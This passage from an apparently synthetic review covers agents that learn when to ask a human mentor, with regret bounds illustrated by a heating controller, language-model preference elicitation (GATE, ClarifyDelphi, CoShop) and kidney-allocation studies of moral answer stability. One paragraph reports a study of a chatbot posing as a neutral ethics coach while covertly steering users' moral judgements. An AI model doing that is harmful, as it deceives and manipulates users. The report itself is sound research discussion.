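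The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations. If this number is finite, the situations may arrive in any order. It is infinite for temperature rules whose threshold can be any temperature, because the opponent can always pick a temperature inside the range where the threshold might still lie. If the threshold can only be 17, 18 or 19 °C, the dimension is 1.

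A simple mentor policy is not enough without local generalisation. Suppose again that the range has about 31,600 sections, that the mentor takes the unusual action in just one of them, and that any disagreement with the mentor is fatal. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has at most about a 3% chance of finding that section, although situations from it come up about 30 times in a million steps. An agent that doesn't find the section will almost certainly make a fatal mistake.

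### The algorithm on a cold night

The algorithm combines a way of learning the mentor's rule with a test for unfamiliar situations. Suppose the bedroom temperature is all that matters, and the agent knows that the mentor heats below 17, 18 or 19 °C, but not which. The agent gives each of the three rules an equal weight. (If there were infinitely many rules, it would first replace them with a finite list that approximates them.) It then repeats these steps:

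1. With a fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor, however familiar the situation is. It then lowers the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a rule at random, with rules of higher weight more likely, and checks which action the rule recommends.
3. It looks through its list of earlier answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
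4. If there is one within a fixed distance, the agent acts alone. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the list.

Suppose the distance is 0.6 degrees and the mentor's actual threshold is 18 °C. At 17.6 °C the list is empty, so the agent asks, and the mentor heats. At 18.4 °C the agent happens to pick the rule "below 19", which recommends heating. The nearest answer in favour of heating is 0.8 degrees away, so the agent asks again and learns to leave the heating off. At 17.9 °C it picks a rule that recommends heating. The answer at 17.6 °C is only 0.3 degrees away, so the agent heats without asking.

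At 18.1 °C the agent picks "below 19" again and heats, because the answer at 17.6 °C is only 0.5 degrees away. This is a mistake. The opposite answer at 18.4 °C is even closer, but the agent looks only at answers that favour the action it is considering.

### Why the proof works

The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the harm from each. The random checks limit the number because they lower the weights of wrong rules until the agent seldom picks one. The familiarity test limits the harm by letting the agent act alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a nearby situation. By local generalisation, the agent's risk then exceeds the mentor's by at most L times the permitted distance. The total regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times this amount.

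Plaut and colleagues also had to show that the familiarity test doesn't produce too many questions. If the agent asks even though the rule it picked had the right answer, the new entry in the list is farther than the permitted distance from every earlier entry with the same answer. Only a limited number of such entries fit into the range. If the rule was wrong, the question counts towards the limited number of wrong recommendations.

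The bounds in the proof give actual figures for the heating example if we scale temperature to run from 0 to 1 and set L = 1:

| Steps | Random checks (share of steps) | All questions, at most | Mistakes, at most | Regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | 27% | 47 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 10% | 11% | 220 | 0.022 |
| 1 billion | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2,200 | 0.0022 |

The agent makes more mistakes in longer runs, but regret falls because the permitted distance shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. The permitted distance is 0.0022 for 10,000 steps and 0.0001 for a million. If the scale covers ten degrees, these are about 0.02 and 0.001 °C, far stricter than the 0.6 degrees in the example.

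Most of the questions are random checks, and their probability stays the same throughout a run. A household that used this agent for 10,000 steps would face a check about every five steps until the end. The guarantee is that agents built for longer runs ask at a lower rate, not that a particular agent asks less as it learns. A standard remedy is to run the algorithm repeatedly, doubling the length each time. The rate then falls from one run to the next, but the short early runs have the weakest guarantees.

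Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm without random checks for situations described by a single number. It divides the range into small intervals and asks once in each interval it visits. It splits any interval it visits often, and asks again if one of the halves contains no earlier answer. It assumes that the mentor's action changes only a limited number of times across the range. With L = 1 and a mentor with one threshold, it can keep regret below 0.25 over a million steps by asking at no more than 2% of them, or below 0.004 by asking at no more than 16%. The guarantee holds if the number of questions grows as T^c for any c between ½ and 1. At c = ½, the square-root rate used as an illustration above, the bound on regret stops shrinking.

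The guarantees weaken quickly as the agent observes more. With QSOM-MORL's 11 observations, the original algorithm would make random checks at 82% of steps in a run of 10,000, and the rate would fall to 1% only in a run of 10⁹² steps. The algorithm would also need a separate yes-or-no learner for each of QSOM-MORL's 45 actions, which multiplies the bounds on questions and regret by 45. In Chaput's test, QSOM-MORL asked questions at only 0.42% of steps, but it had no guarantee about the rest.

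### When actions change what happens next

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. A controller that always heats keeps the pipes from freezing, but it wastes energy the owner wants to save. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world where its actions affect later situations and nobody resets it after a mistake.

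Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two unknown actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. An agent without a mentor can't tell them apart. An agent in Hell would count as successful in much earlier work, because the agent is compared with a better policy only in the situations it reaches, and in Hell every action is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards that the mentor and the agent each get from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as it can be.

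They then proved that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns nearly the mentor's reward, without any changes. Suppose the agent's actions add at most 1 percentage point to the chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ending up there loses at most one unit of reward per step, so the expected loss over a million steps is at most about 10,000. As the added chance approaches zero, so does the average loss per step.

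The resulting theorem limits both the total loss and the number of questions to a multiple of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of observations, with an additional logarithmic factor for the loss. With one observation, the limit grows as T^0.75, and random checks occur at about 3% of steps in a run of a million. With 11 observations, the checks would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁸ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

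### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not use distances between situations. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and of the mentor, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. Unlike the agents above, it observes a reward after each action.

To choose an action, the agent takes the most probable world-models until they account for a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among these models. To decide whether to ask, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their probabilities and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

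Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, provided that its lists of possible worlds and mentor policies include the true ones. They give no rate, so under the theorem a user could face 50 questions or 50 million.

They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. For each such event, the agent's list contains a copy of the true world-model in which rewards drop to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and the worst-case reward for any action that causes the event is zero.

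The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's starting probability. If the copy starts at 0.1%, a β of 95% gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A β of 99.999% limits the risk to 1%. A program with limited computing resources must be able to detect the event from the agent's records, but nobody has to describe the event in advance. The agent's calculations are intractable unless its list of models is very simple, so practical systems could only approximate the ideal that these theorems describe.

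### When a small change reverses the answer

In ethical dilemmas, a small change in the facts can reverse the right answer. Local generalisation can still hold, because it limits the harm of copying an answer from a similar case, not how often answers change. For example, a user who wants the heating on below 18 °C and off above it may barely care whether it is on at 18.1 °C. If the risk of each action changes gradually with the facts and the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalisation follows.

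It fails when a small change in the situation causes a large change in harm. Suppose the owner has promised the neighbours not to take energy from the local grid once its reserves fall below 20%. Taking energy at 19.9% breaks the promise, though taking it at 20.1% does not. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer would rise abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray. They reply that a better description of the situation would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent could likewise record whether the promise applies as a separate yes-or-no observation. But this requires someone to know in advance which distinctions matter. QSOM-MORL instead lets the user draw such boundaries while settling a dilemma.

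If the harm is serious but doesn't affect later situations, the 2025 theorem still applies. It requires local generalisation only for what happens next, not for rewards, because the agent disagrees with the mentor so rarely that even large one-off losses become small when averaged over time. The household would break its promise a limited number of times. If a single breach would permanently end the neighbours' trust, the theorem no longer helps. The example of the one unusual section shows how badly an agent could then fail.

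Cohen and Hutter's result doesn't depend on similarity, so it also covers sharp boundaries. Their agent would probably not be the first to break the promise, even if nobody had told it about the 20% limit. The protection ends after one breach, because the event then has a precedent.

### When the user's answers vary

Plaut and colleagues assume in both papers that the mentor has a fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same situation, whereas people sometimes contradict themselves.

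A mentor's slip during a random check lowers the weight of the correct rule. In the heating example, a single contrary answer in a run of a million steps lowers a weight by less than 1% in the 2024 algorithm, so occasional slips would do little damage. The 2025 version learns faster by assuming that one of its rules fits every answer, but a single contrary answer cuts a rule's weight by 63%.

The other effect is harder to repair. If the slip occurs in an unfamiliar situation, the agent adds the wrong answer to its list and never removes it. That answer then makes the wrong action seem safe in every nearby situation. The proof that each mistake does little harm assumes that every answer in the list is right, so it no longer holds.

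Some results do allow mentors who vary. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the mentor may act suboptimally, provided they take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one. The agent can then outperform the mentor, but the proof assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses about the world.

Cohen and Hutter also allow a mentor who acts at random. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½. The agent sees the rewards, so it can improve on the mentor by learning to take the better action more than half the time. In an ethical dilemma, the user's answer is often the only evidence of which outcome is better, so the agent has no separate reward to help it recognise a mistaken answer.

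### When preferences change

The theorems by Plaut and colleagues also don't cover users who change their minds. The dangers of each action may vary over time, within the limits of local generalisation, but the mentor's policy has to stay the same. If a user changes their mind, the old answers remain in the list, so the old choices still seem safe to the agent.

A low query rate also makes a change in the user's preferences harder to detect. Suppose the agent checks with the user at a random 1% of steps, and the new preference affects one decision in 20. On average, it takes 2,000 steps, or 83 days at one decision an hour, for a check to fall on an affected decision.

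Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so their theorems cover a user whose preferences change in a way that one of the agent's models describes. But their agent, too, eventually asks almost no questions, and after that it can adapt to a change only if the change shows up in the rewards it observes.

The agent could also include the date in its observations, so that a fixed policy can account for the user's changes of mind. By July, an answer from January would be too old to reuse, and the agent would ask again. But the range of dates grows with every step, and in the theorems by Plaut and colleagues, the limit on questions grows with the range of situations. Over a long run, the limit would therefore exceed the number of steps and no longer guarantee that the agent ever acts without asking.

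## Language models that ask users questions

The agents described so far can ask only questions whose form their designers chose. A large language model can write its own questions, such as "Is anyone staying with you tonight?", and interpret the replies, even if its designers didn't anticipate guests.

### Five minutes on stealing bread

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Suppose someone wants a program to make a certain kind of judgement the way they would make it. They could label examples, but a handful of examples may fit several different rules. They could write instructions, but they would probably forget some cases. With GATE, a language model interviews them, and then uses the transcript to predict their judgements. The aim is to minimise

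α × (the person's effort) + β × (disagreement between the predictions and the person's own judgements),

where α and β set how much each part matters. This resembles the first section's comparison between the burden of an interruption and the harm of a wrong decision, but GATE never calculates the sum. In the experiments, everyone had up to five minutes, and the team compared how good the predictions were.

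In the task that concerns morality, the model had to learn when a person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The team tried three kinds of question:

- Edge cases are concrete situations for the person to judge. One was about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, when the thief is in no immediate need.
- Yes-or-no questions are about a general condition, such as whether stealing is ethical if it feeds a starving child.
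- Open-ended questions invite an explanation, for instance of how extreme hunger or poverty affects the person's view of the theft.

People could answer at any length. One participant accepted stealing bread to feed a family but objected to stealing it to get back at the company that makes it. A list of actions like QSOM-MORL's could not have revealed this distinction, because the action is the same in both cases.

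The study had 388 participants across three tasks: the bread task, recommending articles, and deciding which strings look like email addresses. On the bread task, 30 people judged edge cases, 30 answered yes-or-no questions, 31 answered open-ended questions, and 30 wrote a paragraph about their views instead. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the questions. It was instructed to produce the most informative question that earlier ones had not covered, but it did not calculate expected information as DemPref does. Participants then judged new bread scenarios, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each one.

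If GPT-4 estimated a 0.8 probability that the person would say yes, the prediction scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they said no. The team measured how much this score had improved after each minute of conversation and took the area under the curve, so early gains count for more. Over five minutes, a gain of 0.1 that starts after the first minute and lasts to the end has an area of 0.4, while the same gain starting after the fourth minute has an area of 0.1.

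On the bread task, all three kinds of question led to significantly better predictions than no conversation, so a few minutes of answers can help a model predict someone's moral judgements. Yes-or-no questions also did better than the written paragraphs, but with about 30 people per group the difference could be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish that being interviewed works better than writing a paragraph.

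Across the three tasks, participants generally rated answering the questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often as less demanding, especially for edge cases and yes-or-no questions. But as in Chaput's questionnaire, they answered everything in one sitting, so their ratings are weak evidence of how demanding people would find questions that arrive unannounced over several months. GATE also has no rule for when to stop, so the model kept asking until the five minutes were up.

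More generally, the results suggest that people don't fully know their own rules until they see specific cases. Those who wrote about bread rated how well their paragraph covered the important issues at 5.4 out of 7 on average, but lowered this to 4.8 after seeing the test scenarios. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. A QSOM-MORL user who draws a context after seeing a single night is similarly setting a rule before seeing the other cases it will apply to.

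Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human participants. They gave it personas, such as a follower of Kant's ethics, and had it answer the questions. The methods that worked well with these personas also tended to work well with people for articles and email addresses, but not for the bread dilemma. The team suggests that a short description may be too crude to capture how people reason about morality. This result is a reason to be cautious about any moral test with artificial users, including Chaput's proposed ecologists, although those follow explicit rules and don't use a language model.

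### When the questions change the answers

An interview may change the judgement it is meant to record, because each question draws attention to something the person might otherwise have ignored. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph. Similar shares of the two groups said yes to each test scenario, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

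The comparison could easily miss a modest shift. With 91 people in one group and 30 in the other, the shares for a single scenario can differ by 10 percentage points by chance. Opposite shifts would also cancel out, so if the questions made five people stricter and five others more lenient, the share would stay the same.

GPT-4 also had no instruction to persuade anyone, unlike the chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). That chatbot's instructions describe it as a neutral ethics coach, but give it five minutes to "measure and subtly influence" how immoral the user considers an event. It brings up foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences if the user's rating is low, and motives and the pressure of the situation if the rating is high. It has to do this through questions and comparisons, without judging the user or asking them to change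 the rating.

To the user, this conversation could look much like an interview with GATE, since both consist of short questions about what might matter in a case. An agent that learns ethical preferences this way might store a view that its questions created. If the user continues to hold that view, asking again a week later might not expose the problem.

### Asking for the missing fact

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate questions about facts that could reverse a moral judgement. It works with Delphi, an earlier model that takes a short description of an action and outputs the probabilities that the action is bad, acceptable or good. Delphi's weakness is that it uses only the description, which may omit important facts. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee sounds kind, but it isn't if the person is a toddler.

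The training repeats these steps:

1. The question model reads "offering someone a cup of coffee" and writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. A second model invents two answers, one that supports the usual judgement ("a colleague") and one that weakens it ("a toddler").
3. A third model merges each answer with the original description, which gives "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler" in the second case.
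4. Delphi judges both descriptions, and the question model receives a reward that grows with the difference between the two judgements.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are Delphi's two lists of probabilities and M is their average, then

reward = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in the proof about MORAL. Suppose Delphi considers coffee for a colleague 80% likely to be good and 20% likely to be acceptable, and coffee for a toddler 80% likely to be bad and 20% likely to be acceptable. The reward for "Who did you offer it to?" is then 0.8 bits. For "When did you offer it?", the invented answers might be "at breakfast" and "after lunch", and the probability of "good" might fall only from 80% to 70%, with "acceptable" making up the rest. The reward is then about 0.01 bits, so training pushes the model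 towards asking who. (The team also rescales the rewards during training, which doesn't affect their order.)

The reward equals the information that the answer would give about Delphi's judgement if both answers were equally likely, regardless of how likely each one actually is. If only one cup in a hundred goes to a toddler, the expected information falls from 0.8 bits to 0.06, but the reward stays the same. A heating agent trained with this reward might ask every night whether anyone in the house has hypothermia, even though the answer is nearly always no, because a yes would greatly change the judgement.

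To teach the model what a sensible question looks like, the team first had crowdworkers write questions about 6,425 situations, with five workers writing about each one. Two or more workers wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. The instructions discouraged yes-or-no questions, partly to avoid leading ones such as whether the coffee was for a child.

Other crowdworkers evaluated questions about 500 new situations. The team removed questions that workers had found irrelevant or uninformative, then asked whether workers could think of one answer that would support their own judgement and another that would weaken it. On a scale from 0 to 1, ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 for questions that allowed both. Asking why the person did it scored 0.37, and the same question model without reinforcement learning scored 0.34. The training helped, but for more than half of the remaining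 questions, workers could not think of both kinds of answer.

The ranking was different when measured by changes in Delphi's own judgements. One alternative wrote up to 14 questions for each situation and kept the one with the greatest divergence. The answers to these questions reversed Delphi's judgement 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but human workers gave the alternative only 0.35. The questions that change the model's judgement most are evidently not always the ones people find most important. An agent that chooses its questions using a faulty model of the user would have the same problem.

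ClarifyDelphi asks at most three questions about a situation. Pyatkin and colleagues set this limit because the merged descriptions got worse and the questions became repetitive after the third turn. They also found that the first two questions usually brought out the most important facts. The limit applies to each situation separately, and the model starts each one with only its description, so it would ask the same questions again if the same situation came up later.

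ClarifyDelphi also doesn't learn its user's values. Two users who give the same facts get the same judgement, which comes from Delphi and reflects what mostly American crowdworkers consider acceptable. An agent for a particular household would need to replace Delphi with a model of the owner, perhaps one that predicts judgements from an interview as GATE does.

GATE used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and ClarifyDelphi combined two older models, T5 and GPT-3. Newer models would probably merge descriptions more reliably, so the three-turn limit may no longer be necessary. The finding that people overlook parts of their own rules is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns people.

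Two moral tests examine the other half of the problem, applying values the model has already been given. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the model receives a profile that scores each of 60 moral values between 0 and 1, and has to judge a dilemma as someone with that profile would. In *CLASH* (2025), it receives a description of a character and answers questions about a high-stakes dilemma from that character's point of view. Neither test involves asking a user anything, but a real agent would first have to obtain the profile.

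### Paying for a question over many tasks

GATE and ClarifyDelphi handle each conversation separately. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a web agent that books flights, orders supplies and arranges dinners for the same person over a long period. Its method, active preference acquisition, chooses questions by how useful the answers will be in later tasks. The experiments use simulated users and don't involve moral dilemmas, but the method addresses the same problem of asking once and reusing the answer.

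The value of asking about a preference is

expected total gain over later tasks − (0.5 × effort + 0.25 × disclosure risk).

Each question requires a fixed amount of effort, scored between 0 and 1, which counts even if the user refuses to answer. The disclosure risk depends on how sensitive the information is and counts only if the user answers. In an example from the paper, asking about a preference has a total burden of 0.15, and knowing it improves each relevant task by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task never asks, because it would lose 0.10. Over four relevant tasks, the benefit adds up to 0.20, so asking is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to the example in the first section, where one interruption is spread over ten nights.

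To estimate the gain, the agent needs to predict what the user will ask it to do. A language model, Qwen3-8B, suggests preferences that the agent doesn't know yet and estimates how often each of 16 types of task will come up. An ordinary program then solves three sample tasks of each type with and without the answer, averaging over the answers the user might give. The estimated gain is

(expected number of tasks) × (share of samples where the preference matters) × (average gain where it does),

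added up over all types of task. Suppose the agent expects 20 more tasks, of which three are flights. If seat preference matters in two of the three sample flights and knowing it gains 0.1 each time, the total is 3 × ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.2. If asking costs 0.15, the agent asks. With only ten tasks left and half as many flights, the gain is 0.1, so it doesn't.

The agent asks the question with the best value for its effort, recalculates after each answer, and stops when no question is worth asking or it reaches its limit for that interaction. It saves the remaining questions for later and never repeats one the user has refused.

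Wang and colleagues tested this with 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of which were hidden from the agent at the start. The table gives averages over ten tasks, each worth at most 1. Net utility is the task utility minus the penalties for asking questions.

| Method | Questions | Task utility | Net utility | Share of questions with no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 | – |
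| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 | 73% |
| Consider only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 | 31% |
| Active preference acquisition | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 | 39% |
| Perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 | 3% |

Asking every question gives good service but leaves the user worse off than asking none. Active preference acquisition gets 84% of the improvement in service with 28% of the questions. But its advantage over considering only the current task is small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It asks almost twice as many questions as a method that knows the answers and future tasks in advance.

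The difference is clearer when the agent can reuse answers over more tasks. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth learning were worth asking about only because the agent would reuse the answer. The method that considers only the current task learned 5% of these preferences, and active preference acquisition learned 80%. Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, active preference acquisition had a statistically significant advantage of 0.26 in net utility. But the method with perfect foresight learned only 45% of these preferences, which suggests that active preference acquisition asks too readily.

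Over ten tasks, 3.7 questions is a query rate of 0.37 per task. Wang and colleagues report only totals, so their results don't show whether the rate falls over time. There are two good reasons to expect that it does. The agent stores every answer, so it gradually has less to ask, and an answer is worth less when fewer tasks remain. The second reason applies only if the agent knows when its service will end, which a household agent normally wouldn't.

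Some preferences are worth asking about only because the answers will be reused. Active preference acquisition learned many of these before any task needed them, including nearly half over 20 tasks. The method with perfect foresight never asked about them early, though its tie-breaking rule favours waiting. This is encouraging for ethical dilemmas, where people seem to find it easier to answer with a concrete case in front of them. An agent could consider an answer's future uses when deciding whether to ask, but wait until the first real dilemma to ask.

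Other parts of the method would be harder to transfer. Simulated users have fixed preferences, such as always wanting an aisle seat, but whether someone puts comfort before ecology can change from night to night. The simulator also has an exact measure of how much each answer improves a task, whereas in a dilemma someone would have to specify how bad a wrong choice is. Simulated users refuse every highly sensitive question, and moral questions often touch on sensitive matters, such as who in the house is ill or what the household can afford, so people might refuse to give the answers an agent needs most. Wang and colleagues add that real users may be vague, change their minds or find questions more annoying than the model assumes.

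### When there is no preference to report yet

All of these methods assume that the user has an answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often haven't formed one, and that an agent should then help them form one. They borrow a classification of product features from economics. People can state their preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples first for an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation for a "credence" feature, as when choosing between two unfamiliar fabrics.

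The team tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so a designer can't decide in advance which questions need an explanation.

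These percentages count any written preference as a success. Some people may have written one only because they were asked a second time, and nobody checked whether they would give the same answer on another day.

The team then built a simulator, CoShop, in which a language model plays a shopper who is aware of only some of their preferences. The shopper becomes aware of another preference only if the agent mentions the relevant feature in the right way, with a question, an example or an explanation. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The pair succeeds if this is the item the shopper was meant to find. The team simulated 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books.

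None of the five language models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper discover them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when a plain question could reveal any preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The models asked plenty of questions but almost never explained anything, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. Completing the agents' descriptions of example items raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%.

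The results apply quite directly to QSOM-MORL. Respondents who struggled to set ethical thresholds in Chaput's questionnaire may have needed examples rather than more questions about percentages. Someone who doesn't know where the grid's electricity comes from at 2:00 needs an explanation before they can say how much the source matters.

The simulator leaves out the main danger of helping people form moral preferences, which is that the agent may steer them. Each simulated shopper has a fixed target item that determines what they will turn out to want, so the agent can only reveal their preferences. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their shoppers also never forget or revise a preference. A real person might form a different moral view if an explanation mentioned emissions before comfort rather than after it, and there would be no target item to show which view was right.

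### What remains after the conversation

The four systems keep very different records:

| System | What it keeps | How long it uses the record | What the user can see or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | The transcript of the interview | For every later prediction | The user can reread the transcript, but the study didn't test corrections |
| ClarifyDelphi | A description of the situation with the answers merged in | For one situation | The description is plain text, but it contains no record of the user's values |
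| Active preference acquisition | A profile of attributes and values, plus a list of refusals | For all later tasks | Wang and colleagues recommend that users can see, edit and delete entries, but did not test this |
| The agents in CoShop | The conversation and private notes | For one shopping session | The user sees the conversation and the recommendations, but not the notes |

Only active preference acquisition is designed to reuse answers over a long period. Its profile is also the easiest for a user to correct, because an entry such as "seat: aisle" has one meaning and appears in one place. The contexts in QSOM-MORL and the weights in MORAL are harder to revise.

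A transcript can include details that a profile has no entry for, such as why a guest matters. But a user who reads the whole transcript still may not know what the model concludes from it. For example, if the owner once said "Keep it warm, my mother is staying", that could mean comfort comes first when an older person is in the house, when any guest is, or only when the owner's mother is. To find out which meaning the model has inferred, the owner would have to see its predictions for several different guests, much as the participants in GATE judged new scenarios after the interview. Checking and correcting those predictions would take more of the owner's time, but it could reveal a mistaken inference before the agent acts on it.

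## Whether people repeat their answers in kidney allocation

An agent that asks once and reuses the answer assumes that the user would answer the same way on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same moral questions up to 20 times over two weeks. The questions were about who should receive a donated kidney. The stakes are far higher than in heating a bedroom, but both choices involve two options and several considerations, and often neither option is best on all of them.

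### Six questions that kept coming back

In each question, participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The team recruited 30 people for Study One and described the patients by four features: the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, how much they drank before the diagnosis, and their past serious crimes. For Study Two, the team recruited 82 people and used five other features, including years on the waiting list and obesity.

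Most questions paired random patients, but six came back in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The team designed three of them so that nearly everyone would agree and three so that people would disagree. This is one of the controversial questions from Study Two:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
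| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

The team shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make repeated questions harder to recognise. It discarded any session in which a participant gave a kidney to someone whose life the transplant would have shortened by years, treating this as a sign of inattention. It also excluded people who answered fewer than 300 of the 600 questions. This left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

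Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who picks patient A 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80%. With two options, stability can't fall below 50%, because one of them always gets at least half of the answers. Someone who tossed a coin every time would usually score above 50%, because chance rarely splits the answers evenly, and would average about 59% over 20 repetitions.

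In Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three uncontroversial questions, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. In Study One, about 92% of answers to two of the questions meant to be controversial favoured the same patient, and stability on those two was 94% to 95%. It was 89.7% on the only question that really divided people.

Misclicks probably explain few of the changes. In Study Two, a confirmation window appeared after each choice, and participants went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

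Stability varied widely around these averages. On the question in the table, 15 participants gave the same answer every time, while four had a stability below 60%, about what coin flips would produce. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six questions.

### The same instability in other dilemmas

Earlier evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had participants judge the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of those participants switched between saying the person should make the sacrifice and saying they shouldn't.

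This figure can't be compared directly with a stability of 86%, because it counts people whose answers differ between two occasions, while stability measures how often a person gives their usual answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, of the time. The average across participants is lower because some never changed their answers. Based on the averages and spreads in Study Two, a person's two answers to a controversial question would differ about 20% of the time, which is at the top of the range for sacrificial dilemmas.

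Boerstler and colleagues warn against equating sacrificial dilemmas with kidney questions, because people choose whether to act in the first and between two actions in the second. The similar figures suggest that the instability isn't limited to kidney allocation. But both studies used hypothetical cases, and a user who is affected by the decision might answer more consistently, or with less care.

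### Close calls, not careless answers

Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers in Study Two. Half of the answers to repeated questions took six seconds or less, but average stability was slightly lower among answers that took at least nine seconds (92.1%) than among all answers (93.1%). On the controversial questions, people also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10.

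The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either. In one of the uncontroversial questions the patients differed on all five features, as they do in the table above, and stability was still 99.0%. Four of the five features favoured the same patient, so there was little to weigh up.

Whether people repeated their answers depended on how close the choice was for them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave a weight for every feature, and used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On controversial questions, the further apart a participant's scores for the two patients were, the more stable the answers (a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The model predicts this pattern for someone with fixed preferences who answers with some noise. Such a person would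 give their usual answer 86% of the time when the scores differ by 1.8, and 99% of the time when they differ by 4.6.

The test is slightly circular because the team fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated questions. If a participant wavered between two patients, the fitted weights would automatically give those patients similar scores. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a larger study by fitting the weights only to questions that did not repeat. They again found that people were less stable on questions that were close calls for them, and also that people who took more features into account were less stable.

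The study used eight features and up to five sessions, and participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. People who keep returning to a survey and pass its attention checks may well be more consistent than those who drop out, so the figures could understate how often an ordinary user would change an answer.

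People are least likely to repeat their answers on close calls, which is a problem for an agent that tries to ask informative questions, because those answers are also the most informative. Simulations of such agents, which the next section covers, have to account for this.

### What one day's answers reveal about the next

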